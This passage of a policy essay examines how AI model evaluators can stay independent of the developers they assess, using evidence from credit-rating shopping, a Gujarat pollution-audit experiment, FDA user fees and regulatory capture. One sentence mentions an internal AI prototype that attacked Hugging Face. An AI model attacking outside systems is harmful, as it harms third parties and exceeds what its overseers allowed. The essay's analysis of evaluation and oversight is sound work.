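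Evaluators fall outside SB 53 because they are not the developer's employees. They may have more protection in Europe, where the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive extends to people who work for a company's contractors, which could include embedded evaluators. However, it protects people who go public only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act. In the United States, a federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect contractors as well as employees. Grassley was one of the two senators who led the investigation into GSK's treatment of Buse.

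## Who pays and who chooses: lessons from credit ratings

A developer that dislikes an evaluator can quietly hire a different one instead of suing it or attacking its character. Companies that sell bonds have been able to do this for half a century, because they choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Economists have measured some of the effects.

### What a rating is and who pays for it

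A bond is a loan that investors can trade. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay, and of how much investors would recover if it didn't. On the best-known scale, ratings run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for bonds in default. Bonds rated BBB or higher count as investment grade. Many pension funds are allowed to hold only those, and regulators make banks and insurers keep more capital against bonds with lower ratings. A better rating therefore lets the issuer (the company selling the bond) borrow more cheaply.

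Rating agencies used to charge investors, but subscribers could pass the ratings on to people who had not paid. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) relays the observation that agencies began charging issuers in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying spread. By 2008, Standard & Poor's was charging issuers up to 0.0425% of the value of most corporate bonds, or at most $212,500 for a $500 million bond.

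This arrangement, known as issuer-pays, lets everyone see the ratings for free. But an agency's customers then want high ratings, and they can punish a strict agency by taking their next bond elsewhere. Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis about the one questionable deal he had felt able to refuse. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang 2013, *Rating Shopping or Catering?*).

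### Bias from payment and bias from selection

An agency may soften its judgement to keep a customer, which Griffin and colleagues call catering. In ratings shopping, the issuer seeks several ratings, or sounds out several agencies, and uses only the most favourable. This can push ratings up even if no agency softens its judgement.

Suppose three agencies assess the same bond. Each is right on average, but makes random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 notch on the rating scale. If the errors are independent, the highest of the three will on average be 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, notches too high. An issuer that publishes only that rating misleads investors, although every agency did honest work. As with the private model versions on Chatbot Arena, the effect grows with the number tried:

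| Agencies consulted | Average error of the best rating, in notches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

Real agencies use similar data and tend to make similar mistakes, which weakens the effect of shopping. If the correlation between any two agencies' errors is 0.75, the figure for three agencies falls by half, to 0.42. An issuer therefore gains most from shopping when honest experts disagree most, as they often do about new and complicated products.

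Investors can correct for shopping if issuers disclose how many agencies they consulted. An investor who knows that the issuer consulted three agencies can mark the published rating down by 0.85 notches. Catering is much harder to correct for, because outsiders don't know how far an agency softened its view.

Shopping can also make the whole market more lenient over time, even if no agency decides to lower its standards, because strict agencies lose business. If one of the three agencies is lenient by half a notch, it will give the highest of the three ratings to about 48% of bonds instead of a third. If it is strict by half a notch, that share falls to about 21%.

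### The switch to issuer-pays and the rise of Fitch

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, four years before S&P did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them in July 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

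Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in bond quality can't explain the change. Paying customers may also have given S&P better information, but S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where a conflict of interest would have the most effect. This is good evidence that payment influenced the ratings, though the influence was modest.

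Becker and Milbourn studied how ratings changed when issuers gained another agency to choose from. Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of the ratings in the typical industry in 1997 but about a third by 2007, and it grew faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and S&P's ratings became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. They were only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

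Becker and Milbourn think the more likely explanation for this result is that competition reduced the agencies' expected future profits, and so gave them less reason to protect their reputations. Ratings shopping can't easily explain it, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly every publicly issued US corporate bond, even if the issuer refuses to pay, so an issuer can't suppress an unwelcome rating.

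The result is disputed. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) accounted for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. We therefore can't safely conclude that more evaluators make evaluations worse. But neither study found that competition made agencies stricter, so more AI evaluators may not help much if developers still choose among them.

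### Pooled debt and the financial crisis

The largest failures involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A bank creates a CDO by pooling many loans or bonds and selling claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Holders of the top tranche get paid first, so that tranche can deserve an AAA rating even if the pool as a whole doesn't. How large it can safely be depends on how likely the loans or bonds are to default, both individually and together.

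Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs rated by one leading agency. The agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model implied, and it made the largest upward adjustments to the deals that did worst in the model. It also held most AAA tranches only to its default standard for AA, the next category down. Once both departures are accounted for, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

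The deals that received the largest adjustments were downgraded more severely than the others. An analyst may have good reasons to depart from a model, since every model leaves something out, but if the adjustments had reflected such reasons, those deals should have done at least as well as the rest.

Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments within a single agency. They found that the department that issued ratings made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored the same CDOs afterwards. The two departments had different financial incentives, and the CDOs with the more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded.

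Griffin, Nickerson and Tang then studied how the agencies responded to each other, using 716 CDOs with detailed data from both Moody's and S&P. Their disagreements about the underlying loans implied a 10.5% difference in the size of the AAA tranche, yet the two agencies almost always agreed on the final rating. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P typically raised its own result by 7%. Moody's made smaller adjustments in the other direction.

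This looks more like catering than pure shopping. If agencies had rated the deals honestly and issuers had merely hidden the bad ratings, CDOs with two AAA ratings should have been safer than those with one, but they did worse. *The Credit Rating Crisis*, by Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), found the opposite for a related group of products, but its data stopped in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Both practices probably occurred, because an agency has a reason to cater only if its customers can shop.

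The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reached a similar view in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). It blamed inaccurate ratings on the agencies' drive for market share and on pressure from investment banks, but also on poor models and a lack of resources. From July 2007, Moody's and S&P downgraded the vast majority of their AAA ratings on these products to junk. The subcommittee's staff said the sudden mass downgrades were perhaps "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis" (Insurance Journal, 2011).

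With so many causes, the Senate's findings can't show how much of the damage came from issuer-pays. An agency paid by investors could also have underestimated the risk of a nationwide fall in house prices. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank that defends issuer-pays, points out that even among mortgage products, those with lower ratings defaulted more often, so the agencies ranked them broadly correctly. But a rule that lets a fund buy anything rated AAA relies on AAA meaning a very low risk of default, and a correct ranking doesn't protect the fund if every grade is too high.

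### How far reputation disciplines an agency

Rating agencies answer that leniency would hurt their business, because investors would stop believing them and issuers would then have no reason to pay. A former executive vice president of Moody's said in 1995 that preserving its track record was "our bread and butter". Becker and Milbourn cite some evidence for this argument, a study of ratings from 1997 to 2002 that found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest.

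Reputation is a weak restraint on rating agencies when their mistakes take a long time to appear. An agency may first rate a corporate bond 10 or 20 years before the final repayment is due. Reputation is also weak during a temporary boom, because an agency can earn more from lenient ratings now than it would later lose. And if a regulation requires investors to hold bonds with a certain rating, some will want the rating whether or not they believe it.

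AI evaluators get quicker feedback on some judgements. If an evaluator says that a model can't complete a certain kind of task, users may prove it wrong within weeks. A judgement that a catastrophe is very unlikely is much harder to test, because years without one would be consistent with both a 0.1% annual risk and a 3% one. Reputation will therefore do more to keep evaluators honest about what models can do than about the rare disasters that matter most.

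### The plan to assign agencies, and the dispute over private ratings

In 2010 the Senate voted to stop issuers of pooled debt from choosing which agency first rated each new product. The amendment, by Senator Al Franken, would have created a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to assign that agency. Issuers could still have bought additional ratings, but couldn't have avoided the assigned one.

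The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, told the SEC to study the idea before acting. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held the following May, but it never set up the system. Opponents had argued that rating agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might treat an assigned rating as the government's own. The first objection is serious, but a board could give more work to agencies whose past ratings had proved accurate.

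A similar dispute has since arisen over private credit, the loans that investment funds and insurers make directly to companies. American life insurers hold many investments with private ratings, which are not made public. A higher rating lets an insurer hold less capital, so the investor may want a generous rating as much as the borrower does.

Staff at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which American state regulators coordinate, found that private ratings were often higher than their own assessments. Rules that took effect in January 2026 let them challenge a rating that differs from theirs by three notches or more. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in October 2025 that smaller agencies may have commercial reasons to give generous ratings. Defenders of the ratings reply that losses have been low so far, but this is weak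 evidence about loans that have many years left to run.

Changing who pays for ratings makes them more accurate only if the new payer wants accuracy, and investors do not always want it. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Such upgrades let investors earn more while still meeting their capital rules.

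### The Gujarat experiment

Research on credit ratings relies mostly on natural experiments. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, designed and ran an experiment on a similar problem. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where the law required highly polluting factories to submit an independent audit every year.

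Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, well below what an honest audit would have cost. This suggests that auditors often didn't take all the measurements. The system already had safeguards that many people now propose for AI. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reporting, and they could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

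The sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years, while the others kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
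3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The team also arranged repeat readings at factories under the old system to check the ordinary audits. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of factories as just under the limit, which showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit.

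The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But auditors under the new rules still reported more factories just below the limit than the repeat readings showed, so some false reporting continued.

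Factories under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The fall was mainly in water pollution and among the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator behaved. It rarely closed factories for small violations but often took severe action against those that exceeded a limit tenfold. The size of the fall depends partly on a few extreme readings, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think they were genuine.

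The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped in the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, because an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe if there were no repeat checks, and would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

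By a tentative estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator made random assignment permanent (J-PAL, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*) and also adopted a fixed fee (3ie, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*). But the reform was tested for only two years, and factories might eventually learn to bribe the people who do the repeat checks.

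### Who funds AI evaluators now

The best-known AI evaluators depend much less than rating agencies do on fees from the companies they judge. METR refuses payment from developers and relies on donations. Apollo Research started in 2023 with philanthropic grants. Transluce, also a nonprofit, takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Commercial testers are more like rating agencies, since they work for paying clients.

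Some developers pay in kind. OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs and providing devices and temporary workspace. METR used $400,000 worth of free model access in the Hugging Face investigation. That is a large sum for a small nonprofit, but METR couldn't spend it on salaries or rent, as it could a fee.

If an evaluator uses free computing credits from a company only to test that company's models, having the company bear the cost is better than running fewer tests. If the credits also support the evaluator's other research, or continue after the assessment ends, they become income that a critical report could put at risk. Evaluators could reduce this risk by agreeing on the amount in advance and publishing it.

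Even when developers don't pay evaluators, they still choose which ones to admit. The Gujarat experiment suggests that taking this choice away may matter as much as changing who pays, although it did not test the two separately.

Publication rights hinder one kind of shopping for reports, because Anthropic can't commission three from organisations like METR and release only the best if each can publish whatever it concludes. But Anthropic keeps a right of approval over reports by firms new to its models. A developer with that right could hire three such firms and approve only the most favourable report, which would recreate the 0.85 problem exactly. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, and a public register of evaluations would make it easy to detect.

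Developers can also choose an evaluator because it has been lenient in the past, before it has produced any results for their model. Readers can't correct for this by counting reports, because there may be only one.

### What philanthropy leaves unsolved

Grants are better than fees in at least one respect, because donors usually have no direct interest in a favourable report on a particular company. But Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) calls philanthropic money unpredictable and insufficient for a large evaluation industry. Evaluators may also choose projects that interest their donors and leave less fashionable risks unexamined.

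Some donors have investments in the companies under evaluation, and there is evidence that an owner's investments can influence a rater. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) found that Moody's rated important companies more favourably than S&P did when two shareholders, who together owned about 23.5% of Moody's, had invested in those companies. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment.

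A donor has less power over a nonprofit than a large shareholder has over a company, and a nonprofit has no share price to protect. Still, the result strengthens the case for disclosing donors' stakes in AI companies. An evaluator with ten medium-sized donors would also be safer than one with a single large donor, even if all ten had some interest in its findings.

### Other ways to pay and choose

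Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for friendly auditors, as well as cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Other proposals would change who pays the evaluator, who chooses it, or both:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pooled fund | Developers jointly | The fund | Developers can stop contributing |
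| Compulsory levy | Developers, by law | A public body | Developers may lobby the body or the legislature |
| Insurance | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer | Policies may exclude the worst disasters |
| Assignment alone | The developer, at a fixed rate | A third party | Few evaluators are qualified |

Koivula and Tlaie have worked out the first idea in some detail. Each large developer would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and select and pay the evaluators, who would have a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, would help start the fund.

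This proposal would stop any one company from cutting off an evaluator's pay. But if contributions are voluntary, a developer angry about a report could threaten to leave the fund, which would put the fund's managers under the same pressure evaluators face now. Evaluators would also still need developers to give them access. The proposal would work better if companies committed their money several years ahead and agreed to admit any evaluator the fund picked.

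A levy would remove the threat to leave. In the United States, listed companies must pay a fee that supports the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects financial auditors. This is a partial precedent because companies still hire and pay the auditors themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could do the job that the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

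Insurers have a direct reason to want accurate evaluations, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Germany's TÜV inspection organisations grew out of an association that entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. An insurer could similarly offer a developer lower premiums for passing a rigorous evaluation. But an AI failure, unlike a boiler explosion, might harm millions of people at once and cause losses greater than any insurer could pay. Insurers would also have little interest in harms for which developers aren't legally liable. They are therefore better placed to pay for evaluations of ordinary risks, such as losses from faulty code, than of catastrophic ones.

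Having a third party assign auditors comes closest to the Gujarat reform. Illinois, whose law will require annual audits from 2028, could give that job to a public body. It couldn't copy Gujarat exactly, because dozens of audit firms took part there, whereas only a handful of evaluators have the skills needed for frontier AI, and some of them specialise in one kind of risk. Measuring air pollution is also much more standardised than investigating how a company trains its models.

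Random assignment could still work on a small scale. The body could keep a list of qualified evaluators for each type of assessment, let the developer object to one for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest, and then draw at random from the rest. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's systems, which would suit AI evaluation.

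Repeat checks may be easier to introduce than random assignment. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's measurements. If the first evaluator had softened five results, the second would have a 67% chance of rechecking at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁵). The developer would have to keep the exact model and settings available, and someone would have to pay for the extra computing. These checks would work well for test scores and transcripts, but less well for judgements about whether a company's safety culture is adequate.

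Accurate reports also need consequences if they are to change behavior. In Gujarat, the dirtiest factories cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on the auditors' findings. An AI developer that receives an accurate, damning report today mostly risks bad publicity, so better-paid and better-chosen evaluators might improve what the public knows without changing developers' behavior much.

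## Capture of regulators and of evaluation standards

AI evaluators would have more influence if a regulator acted on their findings, as Gujarat's regulator did with the worst polluters, or if a law required developers to let them in. But developers would then have more reason to influence the regulator and to help write the law.

### What counts as capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He thought industries usually prefer protection from new rivals to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. One of his examples was American states' limits on truck loads around 1930, when railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but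 only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the country, limits were stricter where railways relied on short hauls and looser where farmers owned many trucks.

Economists call this capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that later scholars have found capture too easily. They define it as regulation being "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture should do three things:

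1. Say what the public interest is, in terms specific enough for someone else to show they are wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry acted to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

A company's gain from a rule isn't enough to prove capture, since it may come from luck or be a side effect of a good rule. Motive isn't enough either. In an 1892 letter, the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railway commission, because he expected the commission to increasingly take the railways' view. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one man with a stake in the outcome predicted.

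Taking part in writing a rule is even weaker evidence of capture. Suppose eight of the twelve members of a committee on evaluator access work for AI developers, and the final rule lets developers withhold training data. The eight may have protected their employers, or they may have convinced the other four that nobody could keep the data safe. Reading the drafts and the comments made between them would help distinguish these explanations. If an early draft required access to the data, and the requirement disappeared after a company objected without giving a security reason, the accusation of capture would be much stronger.

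Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases, because intent is hard to document. The helpful company described earlier, whose evaluator gradually stopped asking about its weakest safeguards, would meet the standard only if it had intended this to happen. Their strict standard is right for accusing a company of capture, but a looser one is more useful for judging whether to believe an evaluator, because a biased report is equally misleading whether or not the bias was intended.

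Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. They also describe corrosive capture, in which companies weaken rules instead of acquiring them. This kind seems more likely in AI, where there are few rules to acquire. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that a statute's original aims are one workable measure of the public interest.

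### Fees and deadlines at the drug regulator

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Corrosive Capture?*, consider the FDA an obvious suspect of capture because it decides whether a very large and influential industry can sell its products. The industry also pays for much of the agency's work. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay a fee with each application, and in return the FDA promises to decide most applications by a deadline. It now aims to decide 90% of ordinary applications within 10 months and has six months for urgent ones. In 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, and fees of all kinds supplied about half of the FDA's budget.

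The FDA's fees are better than issuer-pays in one way, because a company owes the fee whatever the FDA decides and can't take its application to a more lenient American agency. American Action Forum, a think tank, also notes that the FDA can collect the fees only if Congress maintains a set level of public funding.

But the industry as a whole has some bargaining power. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, next by September 2027, and the FDA first negotiates the terms with the companies. FDA (2026) minutes of one session on finances list nine FDA staff and seven representatives of two trade groups, BIO and PhRMA. BIO (2026) points out that if the law lapsed, the agency would lose its authority to collect fees that pay for a substantial share of its drug reviews.

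Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in a 2008 *New England Journal of Medicine* article that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, meaning a withdrawal or the FDA's strongest warning, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA could not reproduce the figures and pointed out errors. That July, Carpenter published a correction, which KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* summarises. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings, said many were also missing from the FDA's own records, and put the raw data online.

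The percentages come to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so correcting a few mistakes cut the ratio between the groups from nearly five to about three. A gap as large as the corrected one would still arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

It is harder to show that the deadlines caused the gap. Reviewers may take all the available time when they have doubts about a drug, so drugs approved at the last minute would be riskier even if the deadline had no effect on the quality of the review. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. His statement is hard to reconcile with 88 out of 314, so the two sides probably counted differently.

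Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with a longer run of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They found that the deadlines caused approvals to cluster just before them, and that these approvals again had more safety problems. Data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this was because looming deadlines cut short the final discussions about warnings and risk management. This makes it more plausible that the deadlines did some harm, but it doesn't rule out that difficult drugs simply took longer.

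The fees also did a lot of good. Average approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002, and Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, attribute about two thirds of the fall to the fee laws. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimate that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Their "extreme upper bound" for the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons is 56,000 life-years. Subtracting that from the lowest estimate of the benefit still leaves a gain of 124,000. The upper bound excludes harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a late warning, but that harm would have to be more than twice the upper bound to cancel the gain.

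The fee system therefore does not meet the second part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, at least if life-years measure the public interest. Both the industry and patients, above all people with AIDS, bargained for the deadlines, and on balance patients seem to have benefited. A better candidate for capture is a restriction, in force until 2002, that kept the FDA from spending the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, when the mistakes of a rushed review would come to light. Calling it capture would still require evidence that companies had pressed for it.

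For AI evaluators, the finding about deadlines is more worrying than the fees. An evaluator with three days before launch is under much more time pressure than a drug reviewer with ten months, and the developer sets the launch date.

### Sarepta and the power to refuse

In 2025 Sarepta Therapeutics openly defied the FDA. The company makes Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. In 2023 the FDA gave Elevidys accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign of benefit, before proving that patients do better. More than one in ten new drugs since 1992 have been approved this way, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. A larger trial of Elevidys then missed its main goal, but in 2024 the FDA widened the approval to older patients and to those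 who could no longer walk. Peter Marks, a senior FDA official, overruled the agency's reviewers in both the 2023 and 2024 decisions.

In March and June 2025, Sarepta disclosed that two teenagers who could not walk had died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, and it stopped supplying the drug for such patients. In July, news emerged that a patient had also died in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same kind of virus to carry the gene. Sarepta had left this death out of a public update earlier that week.

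On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments voluntarily. The company refused, saying its data showed no new danger to patients who could still walk. Three days later it gave in, explaining it wanted to keep a good working relationship with the agency. On 28 July the FDA said shipments to patients who could walk could resume. In November the agency withdrew the approval for patients who could not walk and added its strongest warning about liver damage.

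Sarepta's objection was valid and specific, and the FDA eventually largely accepted it for the patients it concerned. But the company had just kept quiet about a death, so the FDA had good reason not to rely on Sarepta's reading of the data during its investigation.

Vinay Prasad, the official in charge of the matter, resigned on 29 July after the activist Laura Loomer and others attacked him as disloyal to President Trump. He returned less than two weeks later. The attacks did not address the safety question, and there is no public evidence that Sarepta arranged them.

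Elevidys did not recover quickly. Fidler (2026) reports in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* that Sarepta replaced its chief executive in July 2026 amid falling sales of the drug and growing competition.

Sarepta backed down within three days because it needed the FDA, which could have moved to suspend its licence and had yet to approve other treatments from the company. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, but an AI developer needs no evaluator's approval to release a model, so it can release its next one even after falling out with METR. The FDA also sees the trial data even when the results are bad for the company, and no AI evaluator can count on similar access.

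This power gives companies and politicians a strong reason to put pressure on the few people who hold it. Marks overruled his reviewers twice, and attacks on Prasad briefly drove him out of his job. A second regulator helps a little. In the same month as the dispute, the European Medicines Agency's expert committee judged Elevidys separately and recommended against approving it.

### Who writes the rules for AI evaluation

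No AI evaluator has such power, so for now companies can mainly influence standards. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has produced one of the more detailed accounts of how outside assessment should work. Much of it is sensible. The Forum says that repeating a company's tests often reveals subtle but important issues, and it warns reviewers to watch for companies that use supportive data selectively or treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

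But the document leaves nearly every question of power to the developer. Developers bring in assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths the developers think most useful. The document says assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary". A company's own staff can do open-ended assessments, in which assessors choose their own methods, if they are independent enough of the team that ran the first tests. The forum thinks such assessments are most valuable on models that are about to be released or already on sale, which would leave out the kind of internal prototype that attacked Hugging Face. The document says almost nothing about an evaluator's right to publish.

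The forum says it is describing what its members do, not setting a standard, and it expressly excludes auditing and regulatory compliance. But descriptions can become standards. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices", and an industry body is well placed to define those. This is influence but not yet capture, because no rule has changed.

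Companies also publish their own principles. OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for evaluators, a term broad enough to fit the redactions and delays that its November agreements allow.

The EU's Code of Practice is a better test because it went through several public drafts. Independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand people and organisations took part, but AI developers also got separate workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the developers privileged access. In February 2025, senior executives at Google and Meta publicly attacked the drafts.

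Under the third draft, from March 2025, developers were to obtain independent external assessments of systemic risk before release, including tests of the model. Under the final text, from July 2025, they need only obtain independent tests of the model. The change matters because someone assessing the whole risk could have questioned the company's safeguards and reasoning as well as the model's scores.

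Yet the final text also contains terms that a developer would be unlikely to choose for itself. After releasing a model, companies that sign must give some outside evaluators free access to it, including to a version with fewer safeguards. They may not train on the evaluators' test questions without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules for testing a model or publishing findings. They normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. These terms are close to the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024, although they cover only the evaluators a company admits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The drafting therefore shows weak capture at most, and the evidence that lobbying caused the narrowing is circumstantial.

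In March 2026 the European Commission published draft rules for its own evaluations of AI models. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) analyses them for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. The AI Act mentions access through the developer's interface and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The draft specifies that this covers the model's weights and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission could also make a developer switch off any logging that would let the developer track the tests. As written, the draft would allow much more access than OpenAI gave its evaluators in November.

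The draft is much weaker on who carries out evaluations. When judging whether outside experts are independent, the Commission would consider contracts and other formal ties to a developer from the previous 12 months. Uuk points out that this leaves out research funding, free computing power and seats on advisory boards, and that experts would not have to declare conflicts of interest. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked in the drug industry in the past three years, and the EU's food safety agency requires declarations going back five years. The draft's rules could therefore allow someone with ties to the industry to evaluate a developer. The draft also does not provide for publishing an evaluation's findings, so the public might never learn them.

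European standards committees have received more criticism than any of these. A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing the technical standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies that follow the official standards will be presumed to comply with the law. Corporate Europe Observatory found in 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this shows only that industry took part. The standards don't cover frontier models as such, so they have affected external evaluators very little so far.

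### What became of the audit clauses

American state laws give clearer evidence, because a duty to hire an auditor is either in the text or not.

| Bill | Audit duty at its strongest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (2024) | Independent audit every year from 2026 | In the bill that passed, but the governor vetoed it |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Independent audit every year from 2030 | Removed before the bill passed |
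| New York, RAISE Act (2025) | Independent audit every year | Not in the final law |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Enacted |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The audit clause survived those negotiations, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His main stated reason, that it singled out large models regardless of how risky their use was, had little to do with audits.

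SB 53 was a milder successor to SB 1047. Business groups opposed it, and OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or an agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Shortly before the final votes, its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the audit requirement but kept the requirement that developers disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

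New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble SB 53. By then, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, had announced that it would campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores.

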